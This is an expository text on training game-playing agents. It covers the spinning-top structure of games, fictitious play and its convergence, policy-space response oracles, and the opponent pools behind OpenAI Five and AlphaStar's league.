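People play Go to find out who is more skilful, but they seldom play rock-paper-scissors for that reason. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that games people enjoy have a strong transitive part, meaning that practice makes a player better against nearly everyone, and also have different styles at any given level that beat one another. They hypothesise that the variety of styles is greatest at middling skill and shrinks towards both ends. If height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling at that skill, the game has the shape of a spinning top. It is narrow at the top because few strategies are excellent, and at the bottom because few lose to everything else.

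The middle can be astonishingly wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. A strategy here is a complete plan that fixes a move for every possible position. The proof constructs the plans as follows:

1. Give each strategy its own number, and draw up a table that says which strategy is to win each pairing. Any table will do.
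2. Divide the board into two halves of 180 points, one for each player. In the opening, each player fills its own half in an order that spells out its number. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 binary digits.
3. Each player reads the other's number from the order of the stones and looks up the pairing in the table.
4. The player that is supposed to lose then does so. Go allows players to resign, so either result is still possible at this stage.

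Since any table will do, we can choose one that contains a cycle. In the paper's table, each strategy beats every earlier one, except that the last loses to the first. A trainer who worked through the strategies in order and tested each new agent against all its predecessors would see only wins until the final step.

The same argument applies wherever players can exchange information before the game is decided. In tic-tac-toe they can exchange 5.58 bits, which is enough to produce any table of results among 47 strategies. In ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake they can exchange at least 36,000 bits, if they meet somewhere and signal with 60 tiny movements per second.

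But these strategies spend the opening sending numbers instead of fighting for territory, and they deliberately lose half the time. Czarnecki and colleagues describe them as very weak and unlikely to occur in human play. The theorem shows that Go allows enormous cycles, but it doesn't show that an agent trained to win will encounter one. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't establish the shape of the top either.

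We can expect less cycling among the strongest strategies in games like Go. When a board game has no hidden information or chance, some fixed strategy at least breaks even against every opponent over a pair of games with the sides swapped. Nobody beats that strategy, so it can't belong to a cycle. In poker, a player usually has to randomize to be safe, and every fixed way of playing loses to some opponent.

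### Measuring the top

To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game and had them play each other. Most were search programs that look between 0 and 9 moves ahead and then move at random, with 50 random seeds for each setting. Others used a search method based on simulated games. Some agents searched for ways to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest play. The games were tic-tac-toe, a version of it where completing a line loses, Connect Four, and Go, Hex and Quoridor on 3×3 or 4×4 boards. For StarCraft II, the researchers instead used results among 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

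The paper then sorted the agents into Nash clusters. The first cluster contains the agents that have positive probability in a Nash equilibrium of the whole table of results. The second contains those that have positive probability in an equilibrium of the remaining agents, and so on until no agents are left. A cluster's place in this order indicates skill, and its size shows how many styles a player needs to be safe at that level. In a transitive game with no ties, every cluster has one member. In the earlier game of skill and symbols, if the skill levels are more than c apart, each level forms a cluster of rock, paper and scissors.

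The order of the clusters makes sense because, when two clusters meet and each plays its best mixture of agents, the earlier one never loses on average. Some of its members may still lose to members of the later one.

In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and smaller among weaker and stronger strategies. Several games that mathematicians had devised for study did not follow this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play improved, because a strong player has to choose at random among more and more deployments. Kuhn poker, a bluffing game with three cards, looked similar. The hypothesis may therefore hold for the board games people play but fail for some games of bluffing and guessing.

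The boards were also tiny, so the results are weak evidence about cycling in full-sized Go. The sampling method may itself make the middle look wide, because programs that look far enough ahead to solve a small game will tend to play alike, while those that run out of foresight and move at random will differ. Czarnecki and colleagues partly answer this with a calculation for tic-tac-toe that involves no sampling. They worked out how long a cycle the signalling argument guarantees among players who search to a given depth, and this length fell quickly as the depth increased. For StarCraft, they say they measured the strategies AlphaStar produced, not necessarily the game itself. Early agents are at the bottom there because later ones trained to beat them, not because anyone sampled bad play.

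### How many opponents are enough

The width of the top determines how many opponents an agent needs in training. In a layered game, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within layers. A trainer might keep a fixed number of strategies, accept a new one only if it beats all of them, and then discard one to make room. If a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a trainer that keeps only one strategy replaces rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. If the trainer keeps all three, the next strategy has to come from a higher layer, because nothing in the same layer beats the whole set.

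Czarnecki and colleagues prove in general that training can't get stuck if there is room for as many strategies as the widest layer contains. For games without such tidy layers, they prove a similar result: any strategy that beats every member of a complete Nash cluster must belong to a better cluster.

They tested the idea on the sampled agents. The population started with the k weakest agents. At each step, the weakest agent that beat the current population on average replaced the oldest member. This imitates a learner that stops as soon as it meets the training objective. Small populations cycled, while larger ones became stronger before they also began to cycle. Above a critical size, which differed from game to game, the population reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment.

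The two extreme cases behaved as expected. A population of one was enough to prevent cycling in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, but no population size prevented it in the disc game.

The experiment set a weaker requirement than the theorems, since an agent had to beat the population only on average and could lose to some of its members. It is encouraging that training still worked, but the learner could pick from about 1,000 ready-made agents, whereas a real one has to discover each improvement. Nobody can know the critical population size in advance either, because finding the width of the widest layer would require searching the whole game, which would make training unnecessary.

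A developer can start training higher up the spinning top. An agent that begins by imitating good human players, or that searches ahead before each move, starts above the widest part and needs fewer opponents to keep improving. Czarnecki and colleagues believe this is why quite simple forms of self-play have worked in some games while other games needed elaborate populations of agents.

### Xiangqi

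In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same shape in human play. They analysed more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess). They grouped the players by Elo rating and treated each group as one strategy. The Nash clusters were largest in the middle of the rating range. Cycles of three were most common among groups that won between 40 and 60 percent of the time.

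This agrees with the spinning top but supports it only weakly. A group of players with similar ratings contains many styles, and averaging over them hides cycles between styles. Where two groups had never played each other, Li and colleagues used the result that Elo ratings predict, and such predictions never form a cycle. Chance, however, can create cycles. If luck decides every pairing among three equally good groups, they form a cycle a quarter of the time, and this is most likely to happen in the middle of the range, where groups have the most near-equals.

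The paper also reports a cycle among three successive checkpoints of AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning board games through self-play, trained on xiangqi. The win rates were 62, 54 and 63 percent. The text names the wrong players for the third pairing, but only one reading gives a cycle. Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games, a rate of 54 percent has a standard error of five points, so the second pair could easily be evenly matched, in which case there is no cycle.

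A comparison of two training methods gives better evidence that the choice of opponents matters. AlphaZero trains against the latest version of itself. Li and colleagues built a program, JiangJun, that uses the same kind of search but draws its opponents from a population, with probabilities set by the population's Nash equilibrium. They then trained a new opponent against each finished program to find its weaknesses. The new opponent won 25.5 percent of its games against the AlphaZero program and 8.4 percent against JiangJun. A perfect best response could win at least this often, since the trained opponents only approximated one. JiangJun also beat the AlphaZero program in 85 percent of their games, so some of the difference may reflect JiangJun's greater strength.

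## Training against past versions: fictitious play and OpenAI Five

An agent that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat the earlier ones. The oldest remedy is to train against all of them. George Brown proposed this around 1950 as a procedure for solving zero-sum games and called it fictitious play. OpenAI used a looser version of the idea in 2018 and 2019 to train OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

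### Fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors

In fictitious play, two players meet again and again, and each assumes that the other will go on playing as it has so far. In every round, each player does the following:

1. Count how often the opponent has made each move in the past.
2. Treat these counts as a mixture. An opponent with three rocks in ten rounds plays rock with probability 0.3.
3. Play the best response to that mixture.

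*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) analyzes fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors. Both players face the same choice, so if they break ties the same way, they always make the same move and one set of counts describes them both. In the table below, each score is the total a move would have earned against all the moves so far. Ties go to rock first, then to paper.

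| Round | Past rock, paper, scissors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Paper |
| 5 | 1, 3, 0 | −3 | 1 | 2 | Scissors |
| 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 2 | −4 | 2 | Rock |
| 17 | 8, 3, 5 | 2 | 3 | −5 | Paper |

The players play rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times and so on. They never stop cycling, but each run is two rounds longer than the one before. After n runs they have played n² rounds, and only 2n − 1 of those belong to the latest run, so each run changes the overall mixture less than the previous one did.

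After 100 rounds, the counts are 40 rock, 27 paper and 33 scissors. An opponent who knew this mixture could win 0.07 points per game on average by playing paper. After 10,000 rounds, the counts are 3,400, 3,267 and 3,333, and the opponent could win only 0.0067 points per game. Yet the players are still cycling at both points. Each time they are at the end of a long run of rock, so paper beats their latest strategy every time.

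Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play, the average of past play converges to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The latest strategy need not converge, and in rock-paper-scissors it never does. Using the result therefore requires playing the average, for instance by picking one of the past moves at random in each game. Populations under the replicator equation behaved similarly, since their shares kept cycling while the average over a cycle matched the equilibrium.

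Standard rock-paper-scissors, though, makes the simpler method look better than it is. A player who answers only the latest move cycles through rock, paper and scissors, which also averages out to a third each. Suppose again that rock wins only half a point from scissors, so that the equilibrium is 40 percent rock, 20 percent paper and 40 percent scissors. Answering the latest move still produces a third of each, and an opponent who always plays scissors wins an average of a sixth of a point per game against that mixture. The average in fictitious play converges to the equilibrium proportions.

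### How fast the average converges

In rock-paper-scissors, the most an opponent can win against fictitious play's average strategy falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges this fast in all zero-sum games. The best proven guarantee was far weaker, and it got worse as the number of available moves grew.

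Karlin's conjecture went unrefuted for 55 years, until Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found games in which fictitious play converges more slowly than Karlin conjectured. Their proof relied on an adversary who decides every tie. Wang gave a counterexample that doesn't need this adversary, a game with ten moves per player in which no ties occur after the first round. In that game, the exploitability of the average strategy falls only as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

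Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability falls as t^(−1/k), where t is the number of rounds. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to help construct the games and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. With k = 8, each player has 76 moves, and halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are specially built, and the theorem doesn't establish how common such slowness is. But an agent in a complex game has vastly more than 76 strategies, so Robinson's guarantee alone is not much use to a developer with a limited budget.

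In games that aren't zero-sum, even the average may fail to converge. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists some exceptions, including potential games, in which a single function rises whenever any player improves its own payoff.

### Policy-space response oracles

Counting moves works for rock-paper-scissors, but a strategy for poker or a video game is an entire policy, and finding a best response means training a neural network. Lanctot and colleagues (2017) proposed a general method for this case, called policy-space response oracles, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They were responding to their observation that agents that learn side by side adapt so closely to the policies they meet in training that they do badly against others.

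The method keeps a pool of policies and enlarges it step by step:

1. Start with a pool of one policy, which chooses its moves at random.
2. Let the policies in the pool play one another, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy in the pool.
4. Freeze the pool, and train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the mixture.
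5. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 2.

In step 4 the opponents don't learn, so the new policy has a fixed task, as an agent in a maze does. The target moves only when the pool grows. Several older methods differ only in the mixture they choose in step 3:

| Mixture | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the newest policy | Iterated best response, a close relative of self-play |
| All policies equally | Fictitious play |
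| A Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

If the pool in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock, the double oracle method needs only two more policies. The best response to rock is paper, which beats rock, so the equilibrium of the table is now all paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, which no policy can beat, so the method stops. Fictitious play needed 10,000 rounds to get close to this mixture, but this game is easy for double oracle because it has only three policies.

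Filling the table also takes much more computation as the pool grows. Ten policies form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and each pair has to play many games. A good method should therefore need few policies, but the usual choice of mixture can require many. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proved that for every rule that picks the mixture from the table alone, there are games of any size in which the method either never reaches an equilibrium or first has to add every strategy in the game. The table contains no information about strategies outside the pool, so a new policy can beat the current mixture and still do little to prepare the pool for opponents outside it.

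Global PSRO addresses this problem by testing several additions to the pool before choosing one. In each round, it trains responses to several mixtures, one chosen by a standard rule and the others at random. For each candidate response, it estimates how exploitable the pool would be after adding it, assuming that the pool plays its best possible mixture. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

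Zhang and colleagues tested this on Goofspiel, a game in which players bid for prizes with cards. They gave every method the same number of game steps, including those used on rejected candidates. With 13 cards and 153.6 million steps, Global PSRO's pool had an exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for the standard method with Nash mixtures. The best of the other methods, which also uses one network for many policies, reached 0.132. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, the standard method did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

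These figures are averages over four runs. The Goofspiel figures come from play against trained opponents, because an exact calculation would take too much computation. A better opponent might find weaknesses that these missed. Still, the gap between 0.046 and 0.193 is several times larger than the variation between runs.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) reported another improvement in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They searched for rules for choosing the mixture using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite code and keeps the better versions. They then simplified the resulting rule. Both the original and the simplified rule gave the lowest exploitability among the compared methods in 12 of 18 games, although all 18 were small enough to solve exactly. The main step of the simplified rule is to subtract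 the pool's average payoff from each policy's payoff and favour the policies above the average. The replicator equation makes a similar comparison, but weights the average by how common each type is.

### OpenAI Five and its opponents

Dota 2 is far too large for any of these exact calculations. Two teams of five players, each controlling one character, or hero, try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five makes some 20,000 decisions per hero. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) describe training a single policy, a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers. Five copies of it control the five heroes. Training ran, with interruptions, from June 2018 to April 2019 and used almost no human game data.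 The researchers simplified the game by allowing only 17 of the 117 heroes and leaving out a few items.

The policy played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against past versions. Berner and colleagues say they included past versions to avoid "strategy collapse". A few narrow tricks may be enough to beat the previous version, and an agent that practises only those can forget how to play against other opponents.

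A version from the first week gives a strong agent almost no learning signal. The researchers therefore gave each past version i a quality score qᵢ and drew it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Every ten iterations of training, they added the current version to the pool and gave it the highest score of any version already there. Whenever the current agent beat past version i, that version's score fell:

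qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

Here N is the number of past versions. If the past version won, its score stayed the same.

The division by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. A version with a small pᵢ plays few games, but each loss lowers its qᵢ by more. On average, every game against the pool therefore lowers qᵢ by 0.01/N times the current agent's chance of beating version i, however often that version appears. Suppose there are 100 past versions, and the agent beats one of them 90 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time. After 10,000 games against the pool, qᵢ has fallen by 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first is now a third less likely to appear, relative to the second, than before.

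Scores never rise, but the agent can still face a rarely chosen opponent more often again. If it starts losing to an old version, that version's score stays the same while the others fall, so the version gradually appears more often. The scores also roughly indicate progress. Early in training, when the agent was improving fast, nearly all the past opponents were recent versions. Later they came from a much longer stretch of its history, which suggests that progress had slowed.

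In terms of policy-space response oracles, OpenAI Five's opponent mixture puts 80 percent of the weight on the newest policy. Berner and colleagues compare their method to fictitious play but note that they kept the latest policy instead of the average, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply to their method.

The disc game shows that an agent trained on such a mixture can still cycle. Suppose the agent plays itself 80 percent of the time and otherwise plays a past version chosen uniformly at random. After a few laps, its past versions lie all around the circle, so their effects on the next update nearly cancel out, and the agent keeps circling at about four fifths of its former speed. Past opponents are more useful in a game with a large transitive part, where an agent that forgets a skill loses games and can relearn the skill through practice. Dota 2 is probably such a game, but Berner and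 colleagues report no training run with a different split, so we don't know how much the 20 percent of games against past versions contributed.

### A hand-made reward

A single win or loss after 20,000 decisions gives little information about which decisions were good, so OpenAI's researchers added rewards and penalties for events that human players generally regard as good or bad. Each hero received 5 points when its team won and 2.25 when an enemy outer tower fell. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. Because everything happens on a larger scale late in a game, the researchers reduced all rewards except the one for winning by 40 percent every ten minutes of game time. A setting called team spirit determined how much of its reward a hero shared with its teammates. The researchers raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training, and at 1 the five heroes shared all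 rewards equally.

These rewards alone would not make the game zero-sum, because both teams could score well by collecting gold without fighting. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides collects 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a total of zero. If one hero dies and loses 1 point, each of the five heroes on the other team gains 0.2. The policy's reward against a copy of itself therefore still averages zero, as it would with wins and losses alone.

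The shaped reward was still only a substitute for winning. While investigating a bug, a team member set 128 of the network's numbers to zero. The altered policy won about 55 percent of its games against the original but earned roughly the same shaped reward. The researchers believe that training had missed this improvement because it barely changed the reward. In a smaller experiment, they trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly, but still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently.

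### Changing the game during training

In the earlier sections, the payoff function φ stays the same while the opponents change, but for OpenAI Five φ changed too. Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions of the game with different items and abilities, and the researchers kept adding heroes, actions and information for the network to use. They made more than twenty major changes to the game or the network in ten months. Retraining from scratch after each one would have cost too much, so they developed techniques, which they called surgery, for carrying the trained policy over.

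The basic technique is to enlarge the network without changing its behaviour. For example, the researchers might want to tell it when certain units will next appear. They add inputs for this information but set the weights connecting them to the rest of the network to zero, so the policy at first plays exactly as before. Training then moves the weights away from zero if the information helps. Every past version in the opponent pool needed the same operation. If it had damaged them, the current agent would have practised against weaker opponents from then on.

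Changes to the rules needed more care because they affected both sides at once. Dota 2 lets players pay to bring a dead hero back immediately, which is called buyback. A script made this decision until the researchers handed it to the policy. At first the policy used buyback badly, and so did its opponents, which were copies of it. The policy adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill dropped. The researchers solved this by introducing such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from none to all.

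### Measuring progress against a fixed pool

Self-play results can't show whether a policy is improving, and even one that keeps beating its previous version may be cycling through strategies. The researchers therefore used TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, to rate each new version against a fixed pool of 83 reference agents, most of them frozen checkpoints from OpenAI Five's training. An agent that plays at random has a rating of 0, and the version that beat the world champions has 254. A lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80 percent chance of winning.

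A new version played 750 games against reference agents whose ratings were fixed, so a rating of 200 represented the same level of skill throughout training. This revealed problems that self-play would have hidden, because in every training game one copy of the policy was still beating another. When the researchers later trained a second agent from scratch, its TrueSkill rating fell once it began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on dying and the enemy can pick up. The rating continued to rise with the item banned.

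Rating agents against a fixed pool also has limits. A single number per agent cannot represent a cycle, as the comparison of Elo with the cyclic part of a game showed. New versions played only reference agents within about 10 points of their rating, because other games would have been too one-sided to be informative. The rating would therefore probably not have shown that an agent had forgotten how to beat a much weaker version. The pool came mostly from a single training history, so it could hardly expose a weakness that all those versions shared. Older agents also had to play on the newest version of Dota 2 without having trained on it, which makes the progress look somewhat larger than it was.

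### Results against people and against a successor

Human opponents were a more independent test because they had a different history. In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship. It won all its major matches from October on, and on April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

Two games against one team can't rule out a weakness that other players might find. From April 18 to 21, OpenAI therefore let the public play against OpenAI Five, partly to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, so at least one team won more than once. People abandoned 3,140 games, which the researchers counted as wins for OpenAI Five. Excluding those games, it won 99.0 percent.

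These results show that very few people could beat OpenAI Five in four days, which is a much weaker finding than low exploitability. A best-responding opponent would have unlimited practice against the frozen program, but most of these teams played only a few games. Berner and colleagues don't report training an agent to exploit the program. AlphaStar's developers, working on StarCraft II at the same time, included such exploiters in training.

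After OpenAI Five's match against OG, the researchers trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and network architecture throughout. Training took about two months and a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

Rerun had trained against its own current and past versions and could not have specialised in beating OpenAI Five, so its margin probably reflects greater general strength. It was still improving when the researchers stopped, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill after its many surgeries. OpenAI Five could already beat the best human team, but training against past versions had not brought it close to the best possible play.

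## AlphaStar's league of main agents and exploiters

An agent that practises only against its own past never meets a strategy it has not played itself. If all its versions share a weakness, training doesn't reward fixing it. DeepMind's researchers ran into this problem in StarCraft II, a video game of building and fighting. They added exploiters, agents that train to find weaknesses in other agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting program, AlphaStar, and the league in which it trained.

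### Why plain self-play fails in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings, train armies and fight until one of them has no buildings left. Each plays one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different tactics. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is building.

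They need to know because units counter one another somewhat like rock, paper and scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses three kinds of Protoss army as an example: Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals. An agent that has learned from human games can use all three, but one may be easier to improve than the others. As the agent gets better with that army, it practices less with the other two and does even worse when it tries them. It eventually abandons strategies that would have worked with more training. Its opponent in self-play is a copy with the same gaps, so the agent isn't punished for abandoning them.

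Rediscovering a lost strategy is very hard. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few air units and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training makes it less likely to try them again. To benefit from air units, it would have to find a precise sequence of actions over thousands of decisions.

Fictitious play helps prevent forgetting, but an agent that trains against its past versions won't face a strategy that none of them mastered. DeepMind reports that even this method did not produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

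### Three types of agent

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network for each race to predict human players' actions, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. These networks played better than 84 percent of ranked players, and every agent in the league started as a copy of one of them.

The league had twelve learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, all with the same amount of computing power. Each agent periodically added a checkpoint of itself to the league, and these checkpoints remained possible opponents.

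| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% all past checkpoints, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Main agents, current or past | All past checkpoints |
| Adds a checkpoint | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating everyone in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
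| Returns to the imitation agent | Never | After every checkpoint | After a checkpoint, with 25% probability |

Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps per second, where a step is one decision, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore restarted from a network trained to imitate human players at least once a day, and a league exploiter did so about every two days on average.

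Self-play in this league meant games among the current main agents of all three races. The 15 percent share was a safeguard against forgetting. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the method, shows one way to implement this safeguard. The program first looks for past main exploiters that still beat the main agent soundly. If it finds none, it looks for earlier versions of a main agent that the current one no longer beats reliably. If it finds neither, the main agent plays another self-play game.

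All three types of agent received the same reward for the result of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Exploiters tried to win, as main agents did, but behaved differently because they met different opponents and regularly restarted training. DeepMind's announcement describes exploiters as agents that focus on helping the main agent improve, but nothing in their reward measured that improvement.

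A main exploiter plays only against main agents, so it can succeed with a trick that beats them even if every other agent in the league could easily defeat it. Once the exploiter has added its checkpoint to the league, the main agents have to train against the trick until they can counter it. Meanwhile, the exploiter resets to the model trained by imitating human players and may find a different trick. A league exploiter instead looks for a strategy that no agent in the league can beat.

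In some games, however, the main agents also received small rewards for following a strategy from a human game, while the exploiters did not. Agents differed much more in the first version of the league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an earlier announcement with the same name from January of that year, explains that every agent had its own objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor, and another might have to win while building more of a certain unit.

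### Choosing opponents by win rate

A strong agent beats most of its past opponents nearly every time and learns little from those games. Vinyals and colleagues therefore developed prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses past opponents according to how the agent is doing against them. Let x be the probability that the agent beats opponent B. The chance of drawing B is then

P(B) = f(x) / (sum of f over all candidates)

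The function f gives each opponent its weight. The standard choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which favours opponents that beat the agent. A larger exponent p concentrates more games on the hardest ones, and DI-engine uses p = 2. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Share of games with (1 − x)² | Share of games with x(1 − x) |
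|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 21% |

In the first column of shares, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. They add up to 1.07, so the third share is 0.81/1.07, or 76 percent. In the second column, the weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09.

The standard weighting, (1 − x)², makes the most difference when a successful counter-strategy is rare. In a league of 100 checkpoints, an agent might beat 99 of them in 90 percent of games and the last in only 10 percent, for an average win rate of 89 percent. Learning to draw level with the last opponent would raise that average by only 0.4 points, so playing all opponents equally often would do little to reward the improvement. Under the standard weighting, that opponent would account for 45 percent of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximizing the average result towards maximizing the worst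 one.

This weighting is less suitable for an agent that has just returned to human imitation, because the agent would lose almost every game against the hardest opponents and learn very little. A main exploiter that wins less than 20 percent of its games against the current main agents can therefore play their past checkpoints instead, with the weights x(1 − x). These weights favor opponents near its own level, so it faces harder ones as it improves. Struggling main agents use the same weights.

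### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system in smaller experiments, with Protoss players only, on one map. Training lasted 10 billion steps, a little over two days at the speed of the full league. They started with main agents alone and then added the exploiters:

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
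| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed comparing populations by relative population performance, expressed here as the first population's expected win rate when both populations play their best mixtures of members. In rock-paper-scissors, with a draw counting as half a win, a population with only rock scores 0 percent against one with all three moves. A population with rock and paper scores 33 percent against the same opponent, and one with all three scores 50 percent. The score thus rises as a population covers weaknesses that others could exploit, even if no single member gets stronger.

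The Elo gains are smaller than they look, because the paper's formula for win probability uses e where the usual Elo formula uses 10. Taken literally, the paper's formula gives an agent with a 284-point lead a 67 percent chance of winning, compared with 84 percent under the usual formula and 76 percent under an approximation the paper also prints. The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full league, which may have favoured agents that had trained with exploiters. Each exploiter is an extra learning agent, so the larger leagues probably used more computation in total. Still, both measures improved at each step, and the rise in population performance is hard to dismiss.

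Another experiment left out the exploiters and varied the main agent's opponents:

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column shows the agent's win rate against its most difficult past version, averaged over training. With plain self-play, there was typically an earlier version that the agent could no longer beat. When it also trained against past versions, it won about 70 percent of games against even the most difficult one.

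Plain self-play was nevertheless almost as strong as the combination, since a difference of 21 points means winning about 51 percent of games. Both methods that used only past versions did far worse. So in this experiment, games against the current version made the agent strong, and games against past versions kept it from forgetting. The self-play agent's score of 46 percent was also close to even, which suggests that it had forgotten some things but was not simply going in circles. An agent that had gone through a full cycle would have lost badly to some earlier version, as happened in the disc game.

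### Human games as an anchor

Human games had a larger effect than any part of the league's design. The researchers started every agent from one trained to imitate human players, and throughout training they penalized agents whose action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation agent. They also summarized each human game as the first 20 buildings and units in order, plus a list of what the player built later. In some games the main agent received one of these summaries and earned small rewards for following it, and in the others it played without one.

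| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| With the strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that does nothing is rated 0, the game's built-in "very easy" opponent 418, and its "elite" opponent 603. The agent that learned without human games was therefore weaker than the very easy opponent. Starting from imitation of human games was not enough either, since reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to the rating from imitation alone. The penalty added another 380 points.

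A likely reason is that the penalty works against the narrowing that DeepMind described. Human players use many strategies, and an agent that has to stay close to human play can't drop most of them for the one that happens to be winning. The penalty also compares the agent with a fixed reference, whereas the reward for winning depends on the opponents. The exploiters relied on human games too, because they repeatedly returned to the imitation agent to look for new strategies. The researchers ran the test without human games on main agents alone, so exploiters might have made up for part of the loss.

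### Forty-four days of training

The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 checkpoints. Vinyals and colleagues then had the three main agents play on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. AlphaStar saw the map through a camera view, as people do, and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, approved these conditions.

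In the final evaluation, AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games as Protoss, 18 of 30 as Terran and 18 of 30 as Zerg. Its respective ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 put it above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest of seven divisions. After 27 days of training, it had ranked in the top 0.5 percent. Thirty games per race is a small sample, but the opponents were strong and the three results agree.

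### Evidence that the league did not cycle

The rating shows that AlphaStar became strong, but a strong agent can still lose to some of its own earlier versions. To check for this, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium of the whole league at each point in training. If the league had been cycling, old checkpoints would have kept returning to the equilibrium mixture as they again became good responses to current agents. Instead, recent checkpoints had nearly all the weight. One main-agent checkpoint entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer agents dominated it.

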